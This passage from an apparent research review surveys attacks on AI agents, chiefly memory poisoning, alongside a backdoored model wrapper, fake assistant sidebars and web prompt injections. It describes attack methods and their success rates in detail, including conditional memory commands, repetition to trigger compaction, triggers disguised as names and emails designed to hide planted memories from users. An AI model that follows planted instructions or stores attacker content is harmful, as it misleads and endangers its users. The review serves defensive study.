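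The researchers paired a wrapper with a settings file and made the wrapper alter the answer only if two checks passed. One check compared a hidden marker in the wrapper with a coded value in the settings file, and the other compared the wrapper's own text with a stored fingerprint. Someone inspecting either file alone would have trouble seeing what the pair does. For comparison, the researchers tested clean files, a trigger only in the settings file and a trigger only in the wrapper.

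The researchers ran these versions on fifteen systems, including some that process images. The two-part check worked correctly every time. On the five systems in the main test, the altered output reached the user in 91% to 100% of cases, and in 68% to 82% after they applied one of four defences. The underlying answers stayed mostly intact. In a test of classifying sentences as positive or negative, accuracy fell only from 91.3% to 90.8%, so monitoring accuracy would not reveal the change.

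These high rates are weak evidence about the models, because the check is ordinary program code that runs regardless of what the model writes. The added content was also harmless, usually a visible banner. Attempts to reorder recommendations succeeded only 17.5% of the time, and attempts to reorder sources 0.5%, mainly because few answers contained a suitable list.

The results for the defences are hard to interpret. One of them verified digital signatures on other parts of the system but not on the wrapper or settings, so it could not have blocked the attack, yet the measured rate fell. Signing the whole package would block the attack. The two-part check needs a secret key that isn't in the published files, so someone has to supply it on the machine where the wrapper runs. That seems easier for an insider than for a stranger who uploads a file and hopes people download it.

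### Look-alike assistant windows

Several browsers now have an AI assistant in a sidebar. In October 2025, the browser security company SquareX showed that a malicious extension can imitate this sidebar (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The user types into the copy, and the attacker's software replies, perhaps with a link to a fake login page or a command that gives the attacker control of the computer. The real assistant may never receive the request, so making its model more resistant to prompt injection wouldn't help.

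SquareX demonstrated the attack on Perplexity's Comet browser. Its *AI Sidebar Spoofing* says the attack also works on Brave, Edge and Firefox, and SecurityWeek's *AI Sidebar Spoofing Puts ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity Comet and Other Browsers* adds OpenAI's Atlas. SquareX sells protection against malicious extensions, and its demonstration can't show how many people would fall for the fake sidebar. The attacker must get the extension installed first, and an extension with permission to alter web pages can do a good deal of harm without imitating an assistant. Removing the extension removes the fake sidebar, but the attacker still has any password the user typed into it.

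### Commercial and criminal use

Khodayari and colleagues sorted the injections they found on the web by apparent purpose, sometimes assigning one injection to several categories. The most common purpose was to disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them produce nonsense (8,894 injections). Other purposes included stopping AI systems from reusing personal information or copyrighted work (4,093), exposing automated visitors (3,096), and improving the reputation of a product, website or person (1,521). Only 13 injections were meant to steal data. Many of the site owners were apparently trying to keep AI systems away from their content, so "attack" is a misleading word for many of these injections.

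Google searched the same public web archive and found a similar mixture of pranks, attempts to promote businesses, and messages intended to keep AI agents away. A small number of injections tried to steal data or delete files, but they were unsophisticated and several looked like experiments. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google doesn't say how many there were, so the absolute increase could be small.

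IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* quotes David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the security company Conscia, as saying that attackers are not yet using memory poisoning broadly and that security researchers are the main people demonstrating it. Microsoft says the technique is already widespread, but every case in its investigation involved a real business, "not hackers or scammers", while Kasabji is referring to criminals and other hostile attackers. Companies are clearly trying to plant promotional memories, but neither source gives evidence that criminals are using memory poisoning on any scale. Kasabji is giving his professional judgement and doesn't offer a count.

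A company that wants customers and a criminal who wants payment details can use the same kind of link. Even the commercial links could harm users, since several of Microsoft's examples promoted health or financial sites, where biased advice is risky. They could also help criminals, because Microsoft warns that an assistant told to trust a website may also trust comments that strangers post there.

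The evidence is weaker on criminal use than on commercial use, because criminals have more reason to hide. Both web searches looked for known phrases in an archive that leaves out most social media. They would also have missed any malicious site that showed its instructions only to AI agents and sent the archive's crawler an ordinary page.

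## Getting false content written into long-term memory

An outside attacker usually can't write to an agent's memory store directly, so he has to get the agent to save the false content. Agents save information for several reasons, and he can exploit each one in a different way.

### Four ways an agent comes to save something

Dash and colleagues describe four "write channels", or ways to get false content written into an agent's long-term memory. Their attacker, like the one in Pulipaka and colleagues' model, can only place text where the agent will read it.

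| Channel | What starts the write | What determines the content | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | A sentence telling the agent to remember something | The sentence itself, which the agent stores as given | The model can't reliably separate instructions from data |
| Standing policy in the system prompt | Anything the agent reads that seems to fit the policy | The model's judgement of what is worth keeping | The policy is vague, and the model loses track of who said what |
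| Compaction | The session ends or reaches a length limit | The summarising prompt and the model's summary | The prompt doesn't distinguish trusted from untrusted text, and an outsider can add enough text to reach the limit |
| Experience turned into a procedure | The agent completes a new kind of task, recovers from an error or gets a correction | The model's judgement that the steps are worth reusing | Nothing inspects the procedure before the agent saves it |

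In all four channels, there is typically no check between the decision to save an entry and the save itself.

An explicit instruction on a web page to remember something can work because users give the same kind of instruction. A user who tells an assistant to remember a food allergy expects it to do so without question, and a model that mistakes text on a page for the user's words will save what the text says just as readily. The attacker can also make the instruction conditional. The planted text tells the agent to save an entry if the user says yes. The agent ends its summary with a question that looks like an ordinary offer, and the user's agreement triggers the write.

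An attacker doesn't have to tell an agent to save false content if the agent already has a standing policy of saving that kind of information. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, has an instruction in its system prompt to save relevant or important information. Suppose it reads a network guide that gives a false address where staff should re-enter their passwords to stay connected. Even if the guide contains no instruction to remember the address, the agent may save it as company procedure because it seems important. An attacker can also invent a record of a past success, such as a log of a software set-up in which one step downloads settings from the attacker's server. An agent that records what has worked before may store the log and repeat the step next time.

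Compaction is more likely to keep whatever seems important in a long session, and repetition makes a claim seem important. An attacker can state the same falsehood several times in different words, so that no single sentence stands out and the summary keeps the claim. The attacker can also make the text long enough to trigger compaction while the claim is still in the context window. Triggering compaction is easier with Hermes Agent, another open-source agent, which compacts its memory at 2,200 characters, or roughly 400 words.

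Hermes can also turn a completed task into a "skill", a set of steps that it loads for similar tasks. The agent follows a false step in a skill as an instruction, whereas a false fact only informs the model's reasoning. Hermes revises its skills as it uses them, and it treats any step that ran without an error as sound. Dash and colleagues warn that later steps may come to depend on the attacker's step, which would make it harder to remove. *Benign Alone, Harmful Together* (2026) describes a related attack, EvoBreak, that works through several tasks and stored experiences. Each looks benign on its own, so a check that examined one entry at a time would probably pass them all.

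Researchers have also written to the memories of commercial products. Dash and colleagues cite two demonstrations, both of which used prompt injection. The security researcher Johann Rehberger published one on Google's Gemini in February 2025, and Unit 42, a research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, published one on Amazon Bedrock in October 2025. Rehberger combined prompt injection with what he calls delayed tool invocation, in which the planted text sets up an action for the assistant to take later, like a conditional command.

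### Commands and plausible facts

A command to remember something is recognisable because it contains a verb such as "save" or "store", mentions memory, or claims to describe what the user always wants. A filter can look for these signs before the text reaches the model. The false password address has none of them. It is false because the company doesn't use that address, which a filter can't tell from the wording. Genuine guides contain many similar sentences, so an assistant that refused to remember any of them would be of little use.

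In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) wrote each of their attacks in two versions, one that gave orders and one that stated false facts or made polite requests. PromptArmor, a defence that uses a general-purpose model to look for prompt injections, caught 85% of the orders but only 6% of the other versions. Dash and colleagues similarly found that all four detectors they tested caught fewer plausible facts than commands.

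A plausible false claim is harder to spot, but an agent will save it only if it satisfies the agent's policy on what to keep. Some policies are stricter than others.

### Write rates on two agents

Dash and colleagues built a benchmark, MPBench, to measure how often each kind of attack works. It contains 3,240 cases, each with two sessions. In the first, the agent comes across the attacker's text while carrying out an ordinary task, such as reading a file or checking a calendar. Another model then checks the agent's memory for the attacker's instruction or a paraphrase of it. In the second session, the user asks a related question, and the researchers check whether the agent's response follows the stored instruction. They tested OpenClaw and Hermes, both running on GPT-OSS-120B.

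Their "attack success rate" (ASR) counts every case in which the agent stored the attacker's instruction, even if the entry never had any effect, so it measures only writes to memory. Their "retrieval success rate" (RSR) is the share of stored instructions that changed the agent's behaviour in the second session. A low RSR could mean that the entry was not retrieved, or that it was retrieved and the model ignored it. The end-to-end rate in the table is the product of the two rates.

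| Attack | OpenClaw: written | OpenClaw: effective once written | OpenClaw: end to end | Hermes: written | Hermes: effective once written | Hermes: end to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | 18.25% | 44.23% | 8.1% | 42.67% | 86.33% | 36.8% |
| Conditional command | 67.89% | 13.79% | 9.4% | 76.00% | 92.76% | 70.5% |
| Repeated claim, saved at compaction | 45.10% | 11.31% | 5.1% | 85.17% | 69.86% | 59.5% |
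| Plausible fact | 8.33% | 5.93% | 0.5% | 64.50% | 42.12% | 27.2% |
| False record of a past success | 31.67% | 11.72% | 3.7% | 73.33% | 35.45% | 26.0% |
| False step in a skill | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58.33% | 61.67% | 36.0% |

OpenClaw stored 67.89% of conditional commands and 18.25% of explicit ones. But only 13.79% of the stored conditional commands took effect in the second session, compared with 44.23% of the stored explicit ones. The end-to-end rates were therefore close, at about 9.4% and 8.1%, and comparing only the write rates would greatly overestimate the difference in danger.

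Stored conditional commands probably had so little effect on OpenClaw mainly because the model often didn't retrieve them, though Dash and colleagues don't give an explanation. OpenClaw's model receives a memory only if it calls a search tool and the search finds the entry. Hermes puts its saved memories into the system prompt at the start of every session. The same model acted on 92.76% of the stored commands there, so it evidently follows such commands when they are in its context. The two agents also have different system prompts, however, which could affect how the model treats a memory.

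The gap in write rates was largest for plausible facts, which OpenClaw stored 8.33% of the time and Hermes 64.50%. Both used the same model, so the difference must come from the software and prompts around it. Hermes has a broader policy on what to save. Dash and colleagues conclude that the features that help an agent with long tasks, such as saving freely and loading memories automatically, also make it easier to poison.

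Some of the OpenClaw figures rest on very few cases. If all 600 of the benchmark's plausible facts ran on OpenClaw, it stored about 50, and only about three affected the second session. The tests also involve just one model. For email, Slack and web browsing, the researchers supplied the attacker's text directly, labelled it as outside data, and told the agent not to trust it. An agent that fetched the same text through its own tools might not get such a warning, so its write rate could be higher. The effect on later sessions could be lower in practice, because the second test session always includes a question related to the stored entry, whereas a real user might not ask one for months.

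### From access to the store to ordinary conversation

Early research on poisoned memory focused on what a harmful record could do once it was stored. AgentPoison, an attack published in 2024, places records directly in the agent's memory or document collection, each pairing a trigger with a harmful action. When a later query contains the trigger, the agent retrieves the records and imitates them. The attacker therefore needs permission to write to the store and a way to get the trigger into the query, and few outsiders have either.

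*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents MINJA, an attack that removes both requirements and uses only ordinary queries. It targets agents that learn from their own past work. Such an agent stores each question q with the reasoning R used to answer it. When a new question arrives, the agent retrieves the k most similar records, (q₁, R₁) to (q_k, R_k), and uses them as worked examples.

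Suppose the agent answers questions about hospital records, and the attacker wants any question about patient A to return the data of patient B. The attacker asks about A and adds a false reason for looking under B. The agent accepts the reason, looks up B, and stores the question and its own reasoning in memory. The attacker then repeats the question with less and less of the false reason, and the agent keeps looking up B because it imitates its earlier entries. Eventually the memory contains a normal-looking question about A with reasoning that leads to B. When a doctor later asks about A, the agent is likely to retrieve this entry because the two questions are so similar.

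Dong and colleagues tested MINJA on a shopping agent, a medical records agent and a general question-answering agent. On average, the attack got its records stored 98.2% of the time and produced the intended false reasoning 76.8% of the time. These results assume that all users share one memory bank. If each user had a separate memory, the attacker would poison only his own. Dong and colleagues say that shared memory is common in existing agents, and that where memories are separate, hijacking a user's account is still more realistic than breaking into the database.

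Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, argue that MINJA's test conditions were idealised, with little in the agent's memory before the attack. They repeated the attack on a medical records agent, varying how many records its memory already held and how many it retrieved for each question.

| Records before the attack | Records retrieved | Attack success, GPT-4o-mini | Attack success, Llama 3.1 8B |
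|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 62% | 53% |
| 6 | 3 | about 6% | 0% |
| 6 | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| 6 | 10 | 38% | 27% |

Six ordinary records in the agent's memory stopped nearly all the attacks when the agent retrieved only three records. Two of the six were correct answers to other questions about the same patient, and they resembled the doctor's question more closely than the poisoned records did. When the agent retrieved more records, the poisoned ones were again among them. Increasing the number of attack queries from two to four made little difference.

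Sunil and colleagues also report an "injection success rate", which fell from 100% to about 26% for GPT-4o-mini. They attribute the drop to the agent selecting the poisoned records less often for its context window, which would make it a fall in recall rather than in the write rate. For Llama, they describe the same measure as the share of injections that the agent accepted into memory, and it stayed above 99%. The two figures therefore don't seem to measure the same thing.

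The criticism is fair, but the study used only one pair of patients and one question, which is too little to settle how dangerous MINJA is. Sunil and colleagues may also have tested a weaker version of the attack. In the study's example, the attack queries still contain the false reason and patient B's number, whereas Dong and colleagues keep shortening the queries until the stored question looks normal. Sunil and colleagues expect a real hospital system, with millions of records, to be very hard to poison. But the difficulty depends on how many correct records resemble the doctor's question, and there may be none for a patient nobody has asked about before.

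### Surviving extraction and rewriting

AgentPoison and MINJA both work best when the system stores text mostly unchanged. Many newer memory systems are more selective. Mem0, for example, uses a model to pick out the important facts in a conversation, rewrite them as short entries and update existing entries.

*MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can disrupt attacks that depend on a trigger. The system may discard the trigger because it looks irrelevant. It may store the trigger and the false content as separate entries, so that a search for one doesn't find the other. Or it may reword the trigger until it no longer matches the later query. MINJA's long chains of reasoning can break up in the same way.

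The researchers gave each test agent 2,000 ordinary memories and then tried to add a single poisoned one. On a personal assistant that stored text unchanged, AgentPoison changed the answers to 72% of triggered questions, and MINJA changed 45%. With Mem0, the rates fell to 2% and 3%. AgentPoison normally writes directly to the memory store, so the researchers adapted it to work through conversation. They also limited MINJA to one poisoned record, and both attacks might do better with more records.

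Their own attack, MemPoison, had a 95% success rate with Mem0. It ties the trigger and the false content into one statement that makes little sense if the system separates them. It also makes the trigger look like the name of a person, place or organisation, because models tend to copy names exactly when they rewrite a passage. It uses a trigger that gives any text containing it a distinctive position in the system's search index, so the system retrieves the poisoned entry only for questions that contain the trigger. The success rate dropped to zero without the linking statement and to 68% without the resemblance to a name.

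For comparison, the researchers also tried to plant the false content without a trigger. The three selective memory systems stored it between 87% and 100% of the time. A plain false statement looks like the kind of fact these systems are meant to extract, so they rarely filter it out. Getting them to keep a trigger's specific wording with the statement is harder. An attacker who is satisfied with the entry being retrieved whenever its subject comes up doesn't need a trigger.

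Poisoned entries can also survive later changes to the store. After planting the poisoned memory, the researchers ran 40 rounds of harmless conversation, during which the system merged, updated or forgot entries. The attack still succeeded at least 90% of the time.

The choice of model mattered more when the model helped decide what to save, as it does on Hermes. When a separate memory system did the writing, MemPoison succeeded 88% of the time against an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6. On Hermes, the same model stored the poisoned entry 20% of the time, and the attack succeeded 12% of the time. Most of the protection came from not storing the entry, since stored entries still worked more than half the time. Other models gave much less protection on Hermes. GPT-5.4 stored the entry 83% of the time, and four of the seven models tested stored it every time.

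Wang and colleagues attribute Opus 4.6's resistance to its safety training. The Hermes test used harmful medical advice, which a model may recognise more easily than a wrong email address. The researchers also entered the advice through the normal chat window, as if it were the user's own preference, so the test does not show what the agent would save from a stranger's web page.

### Attacks through a single email

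An attacker using email needs only the victim's address and an agent that reads the inbox, not an account with the agent or a memory shared with the victim. Two attacks from July 2026, GhostWriter and MemGhost, test this route.

Torres and colleagues developed GhostWriter, an attack that plants false memories through emails and calendar invitations. In one scenario, the attacker sends an email giving a false new address for a colleague. The assistant saves the address and later sends messages meant for the colleague to the attacker. The researchers ran 16 scenarios, five times each, on five memory designs with four models. Every assistant began with memories of a simulated working week, so the attack didn't benefit from an empty store.

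The assistants stored the attacker's content about 98% of the time. This figure reflects the memory designs more than how well the emails were crafted, because agents with long-term memory tend to keep every interaction. Only Mem0 and ExpeL, which transform incoming material before saving it, ever lost the false content. With GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the assistants retrieved the content in a later session about 94% of the time. Across all models and designs, it took effect about 60% of the time. This is reported as the rate after retrieval, so the rate for the whole attack should be somewhat lower.

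ExpeL was the hardest design to influence, with rates of 28% to 63% depending on the model. It stores past attempts at tasks as examples, and models seem to treat an example as less authoritative than a fact. However, ExpeL was still vulnerable to orders, even though it resisted plausible facts. When the researchers sent the assistants a standard prompt injection, not adapted for memory, most designs stored it but almost never acted on it later, while ExpeL followed it about 92% of the time.

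*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard for success: the agent must store the false memory, the reply the user sees must not reveal this, and the memory must affect a later session. The attacker sends one email and never learns how the agent responded.

MemGhost is an attack model trained to write emails that plant false memories in personal AI agents. The researchers trained it on a local imitation of such an agent, rewarding emails that planted the memory without any sign in the agent's reply. The reward was five times as high when the memory went into a file that the agent loads every session as when the agent would have to search for it. MemGhost therefore learned to write emails that put the memory where the agent would almost certainly recall it.

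The researchers tested it on 56 new cases, using a real email server and a mixture of harmless messages. The agent checked the inbox either on a schedule while the user was away (background mode) or when the user asked it to (foreground mode).

| Model | Background: stored | Background: hidden | Background: end to end | Foreground: stored | Foreground: hidden | Foreground: end to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
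| GPT-5.4 | 96.4% | 100% | 87.5% | 94.6% | 82.1% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% | 73.2% | 71.4% | 51.8% | 51.8% | 48.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.9% | 94.6% | 80.4% | 92.9% | 80.4% | 71.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 94.6% | 94.6% | 78.6% | 98.2% | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 96.4% | 100% | 91.1% | 89.3% | 96.4% | 76.8% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 96.4% | 87.5% | 75.0% | 96.4% | 51.8% | 42.9% |

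The attacks worked less well on every model when the user was present (foreground mode). MiniMax-M2.5 still stored nearly all the false memories, but it usually described what it was doing, so the user had a chance to notice. Sonnet 4.6 was the only model that often failed to store the memory, and when it did, its reply almost always revealed the attempt.

The researchers also tried asking the agent to report what it had checked and done. On OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, the end-to-end rate fell from 75.0% to 1.8%. The agent still stored the false memory 67.9% of the time, so the user would have to read the report and remove the entry. In background mode, there may be no report, because the agent contacts the user only when it finds something that meets a condition the user set.

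The high end-to-end rates depend partly on how Zhang and colleagues chose their cases. They placed each of 200 false memories directly in OpenClaw's store and kept only the 108 that changed GPT-5.4's behaviour. If the other 92 never worked but were just as easy to store, GPT-5.4's background rate of 87.5% would fall to about 47% across all 200. The write rates are more reliable because the selection did not affect how convincing the emails were. But an attacker could run the same selection before sending anything, and the higher figure would then be the relevant one.

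Write rates also depend heavily on the attacker's effort. Five simpler attacks, which told the agent to save the memory and keep quiet about it, never stored anything with GPT-5.4 or Sonnet 4.6. The attacks by Pulipaka and colleagues, in a different set-up, had a write rate of only 7.5% against Sonnet 4.6, compared with 51.8% to 73.2% for MemGhost. A low write rate is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the testers tried about as hard as a determined attacker would.

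## How stored false content is recalled, spreads and takes effect

A stored false entry has no effect until the system recalls it in a later session. Recall depends on how the system selects memories and on what the user asks.

### How systems select memories

Some systems use similarity search, which converts each stored entry and each new request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then returns the k entries whose numbers are closest to those of the request. Other systems show the request and all the stored entries to a separate model, which selects the ones it rates as useful. The simplest approach is to load every entry into the context window and rely on the main model to use the relevant ones.

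Pulipaka and colleagues compared these methods on 400 false memories. Half concerned conversation, such as a made-up preference or belief, and half concerned what an agent should do, such as where to upload files. They mixed the false memories with ordinary ones and started a new session. The user's request was related to the false memory in half the cases. The table gives the range of recall rates across six models.

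| Method | Conversation, related | Conversation, unrelated | Agent task, related | Agent task, unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity search, 15 entries | 97–99% | 34–44% | 100% | 99% |
| Similarity search, 5 entries | 90–92% | 3–6% | 100% | 98–99% |
| Separate model | 90–95% | 3–8% | 94–98% | 13–18% |
| Load everything | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When the request was related to the false memory, every method retrieved it at least 90% of the time. The methods differed on unrelated requests. Similarity search always returns k entries, however poor the match. The store held 40 to 60 memories, so a random selection of 15 would include the false one 25–38% of the time. The measured rate for unrelated conversations was not much higher, at 34–44%, and returning only 5 entries cut it to 3–6%.

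Returning fewer entries did not help with agent tasks. Pulipaka and colleagues attribute this to the resemblance between agents' tasks and the false memories, which read like working instructions. The ordinary memories may also have contributed. If most of them were about the user's life rather than servers and files, the false entry would have been the closest match to almost any agent task. An agent with years of real work in its memory might have genuine entries that match the task just as well. The comparison with the separate model is also inexact, because the researchers enlarged the store only for similarity search.

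An attacker can also word a false memory so that a search is more likely to find it. Pulipaka and colleagues had a model rewrite each false memory to bring it closer to a set of questions a user might ask. The attacker has to guess the subject of the later question but not its wording.

However, improving one stage of an attack can weaken another. Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*, tested four published attacks on four memory systems. Tuning the attacker's text for recall made the false content less likely to enter memory, lowering the average write rate from 59.4% to 47.3%. The memory systems also reworded the text as they saved it, and recall was 77.9% for the reworded text, compared with 93.1% when the researchers put the original text straight into the store.

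Multiplying the higher figure in each pair gives an estimate of about 55% of attempts reaching recall, while multiplying the lower figures gives about 37%. It is therefore safe to multiply rates from separate experiments only if the same text goes through every stage.

### Related and unrelated requests

Pulipaka and colleagues call their attack "sleeper memory poisoning" because the false memory lies dormant until a later session. They built 700 test cases, each pairing a document with a false memory for the attacker to plant. The documents came from 15 sources, including news articles, legal filings, patents and code. Of the false memories, 500 were meant to influence conversation and 200 an agent's actions. The researchers used one reusable template for all of them, which they developed by having one model propose versions and another criticise the failures.

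In one set-up the assistant saved memories itself, and in the other a separate program did. The program saw only the user's question and the assistant's reply, so it could store the false memory only if it appeared in the reply. As a result, false memories were usually stored less often. For memories meant to influence conversation, the rate fell from 99.8% to 75.0% with GPT-5.5 and from 64.2% to 13.6% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The rate also depended on which model the separate program used. On the same conversations, Claude Haiku 4.5 stored the false memory 24.3% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 63.8%.

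The next table gives write rates for assistants that saved their own memories, use rates on related requests, and end-to-end rates on related requests with a separate model handling recall.

| Model | Conversation: written | Conversation: used | Conversation: end to end | Agent: written | Agent: used | Agent: end to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 42% | 41.0% | 97.0% | 83% | 63.0% |
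| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 54% | 58.0% | 91.5% | 79% | 65.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 69% | 52.0% | 6.5% | 60% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 83% | 73.9% | 67.0% | 89% | 60.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 78% | 69.0% | 81.0% | 82% | 66.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 85% | Not reported | 88.5% | 80% | Not reported |

The end-to-end rates don't equal the product of the other columns because they come from a separate calculation on fewer cases, with its own write, recall and use rates. Sonnet's end-to-end rate is 3.0% because three of 100 attempts stored a memory, and the agent later used all three. Its write rate of 6.5% corresponds to 13 of 200 attempts, though the researchers count 15 elsewhere.

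In Pulipaka and colleagues' results, the recall rate for false memories was 94–98%, and the use rate for related tasks was 60–89%. In their introduction, however, they describe 60–89% as the rate at which agents retrieved false memories.

GPT-5.4 was the model least likely to use false memories in conversation, but as an agent it acted on 83% of them. How a model behaves in conversation is evidently a poor guide to how it will behave with tools.

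False memories had much less effect when the request was unrelated to them. Even with the memory in the context window, the use rate was 0–6% in conversation and 6–17% in agent tasks. The separate model's low recall reduced the end-to-end rates to 0–1% and 0–5%. Pulipaka and colleagues attribute the gap to how well a false memory passes for useful background. If a task involves files, for example, a model can follow a false preference about file uploads while doing what the user asked.

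Their estimates for similarity search on unrelated agent tasks are higher, reaching 27.5% for Gemini, but that figure is unreliable because it relies on a use rate measured when the separate model did the recall. That model had recalled only 12 of 66 stored memories, presumably those that looked most relevant, and Gemini acted on five of them. When the researchers loaded all the memories, the end-to-end rate was 7%. Selective recall leaves out memories that a model would have ignored, which makes the use rate look higher.

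How often agents acted on false memories also varied with the kind of memory and the agent's job. Memories meant to make an agent leak data were among the hardest to plant, but once they were in context, every model acted on at least 44% of them across related and unrelated tasks combined. A request to send files elsewhere may look suspicious in a stranger's document but ordinary among a user's stored preferences. Agents doing server administration acted on false memories in 27 of 30 runs, compared with 5 of 54 for agents managing social media.

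When an agent didn't act on a false memory, it usually ignored the memory without saying so. GPT-5.4 refused openly in 6 of the 103 runs in which it didn't act, and Sonnet in 49 of 134. Ignoring the memory protects the user in that session, but the entry is still stored when the next related request comes.

The researchers also tried some attacks by hand on the public websites of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi did in 22 of 25. These attacks had already succeeded in the main tests, so the results show that the attack works on real products, but not how often a new attempt would succeed.

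### One false entry over many sessions

Pulipaka and colleagues gave each false memory one later session to take effect. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft and Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, followed planted text through runs of 3 to 60 sessions. The researchers joined office, travel, banking and messaging tasks into 155 sequences. Each task is a separate session, and the same memory carries over from task to task.

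The researchers plant the text once, normally in a tool result during the first session. The text is an instruction to do something easy to check, such as email a particular address, transfer $10 or recommend a certain hotel. The researchers then let the agent continue with ordinary tasks.

They tested five open-source memory systems:

- A-MEM keeps a note on each session, links it to related notes and sometimes revises older ones.
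- Graphiti stores each session and extracts a network of facts about people and things, and its search returns only the facts.
- Letta keeps a small core memory that it always loads, along with past conversations and an archive that it searches.
- Mem0 extracts separate facts and searches them.
- Memora also extracts facts, but links each one to the session it came from and can load that session too.

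The main measurements used GPT-5.6 Luna. In this study, "RSR" is a recall rate, the share of all later sessions in which the planted content came back. Its denominator includes runs in which the system never stored the content. Dash and colleagues' tests use the same name for a different measure. The table also gives the share of later tasks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted, and the share of runs in which this happened at least once. "Plain" text is the researchers' starting version, and "tuned" text is the version that another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, revised for each memory system. In these runs, all the tasks came from one field, such as banking.

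| Memory system | Plain: recall | Plain: tasks affected | Plain: runs affected | Tuned: recall | Tuned: tasks affected | Tuned: runs affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 89.8% | 21.0% | 45.7% | 93.4% | 44.0% | 71.0% |
| Graphiti | 33.4% | 7.8% | 24.7% | 30.6% | 9.3% | 30.1% |
| Letta | 64.9% | 15.3% | 16.7% | 72.2% | 46.3% | 50.5% |
| Mem0 | 56.7% | 7.9% | 14.5% | 71.7% | 21.0% | 39.8% |
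| Memora | 86.2% | 20.4% | 38.7% | 92.8% | 29.8% | 66.7% |

With plain text, every system except Mem0 stored some form of the planted content at least 97% of the time, so differences in whether systems stored it can't explain most of the variation. Graphiti often kept the text but didn't return it. In one banking run, the stored session contained the text word for word, but the facts Graphiti gave the agent left it out. Memora could return planted text that its search hadn't found directly. In one run, the search found only harmless facts, but a link from one of them brought in the whole session in which the agent had read the planted text.

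The tuned text was more effective mainly because the agent followed it more often after recall. On Letta, recall rose by about 7 percentage points, while the use rate rose from 23.6% to 64.1%. GPT-5.6 Sol received a description of the memory system and feedback from practice runs in a separate environment, but had no access to the benchmark's tasks.

Testing only the first session would have missed much of the attack's effect. With tuned text, agents using A-MEM carried out the attacker's request in 19.4% of first sessions but 44.0% of later tasks. Agents using Mem0 did so in 9.7% and 21.0%, respectively.

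The same tuned text also worked on other models, to very different degrees. With Letta, GLM-5.3-Flash received the planted content in every later session but acted on it in 15.1%. With Graphiti, GPT-5.4-mini received it in 38.1% of sessions and acted on it in 0.3%. But with Memora, GPT-5.4-mini was affected in 48.7% of tasks, more than any other model. Results for a model or a memory system alone don't predict how the combination will behave, so the two have to be tested together.

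### The original entry and its copies

Planted content can stay in memory in two ways. Yang and colleagues call it persistence when a later session recalls an entry that the system wrote or changed during the first session, and propagation when the recalled entry picked up the content after that session.

Stored false content can spread when an agent acts on it. For example, an agent may recall a false rule to send copies of invoices to an outside address, and follow it. When the session ends, the system saves a record of the work, including the invoice sent to that address. The next search may find the false rule, the record of the agent following it, or both. A memory system can also spread the content by itself, by merging it into a previously harmless entry.

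The next table covers only sessions in which planted content was retrieved, grouped by which entries the agent received. Each cell gives the figure for plain text first, then the figure for tuned text.

| Memory system | Original only | Later entries only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 60% → 37% | 8% → 13% | 32% → 50% |
| Graphiti | 82% → 63% | 5% → 18% | 13% → 20% |
| Letta | 77% → 46% | 2% → 1% | 21% → 53% |
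| Mem0 | 78% → 54% | 1% → 4% | 21% → 42% |
| Memora | 62% → 48% | 7% → 12% | 31% → 40% |

With tuned text, 37% to 63% of these sessions included at least one later entry. Deleting the original would have left those later entries in place.

Yang and colleagues suggest that several entries with the same instruction may make it look like an established rule and so make the agent more likely to follow it. That is plausible, but the causation could also run the other way, because an agent that follows the instruction more often produces more records of having done so. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and the two effects may well reinforce each other.

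The design probably limits how far the content spreads. Before each save, the researchers remove recalled memories from the session record, so the system can't directly copy an old entry into a new one. A product that saved or summarised the whole context window would lack this safeguard, and a false entry could spread even in sessions where the agent ignored it.

### Distance and older memories

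The researchers also ran 31 sequences that mixed all four fields, with each of four attack goals. As in the tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, relevance had more effect on whether the agent used planted content than on whether it recalled it. With A-MEM, the agent recalled planted content in 82% of later sessions in the attacker's chosen field and 66% of those in other fields. It then acted on the content 27% of the time in the chosen field and 5% of the time in the others.

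In four of the five systems, agents did what the attacker wanted less often 31 or more sessions after the first one than they did in the first ten, and recall mostly fell too. In the fifth system, Letta, agents did what the attacker wanted in about 15% of tasks throughout, and recall stayed above 50%, probably because the planted content had entered the core memory that Letta loads every time.

The evidence for the longest distances is weak, because only six of the 31 sequences have more than 30 sessions. Also, when a run starts with an empty memory, a new false entry has few others to compete with at first. Ordinary entries then build up, which may contribute to the decline as much as the passage of time does.

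The researchers tested the effect of competition by filling the memory with about 50 ordinary conversations before the first task. The table compares the results with those on the same tasks with an empty memory.

| Memory system | Recall: empty | Recall: filled | Tasks affected: empty | Tasks affected: filled | Runs affected: empty | Runs affected: filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 70.0% | 38.0% | 8.2% | 4.7% | 46.8% | 31.5% |
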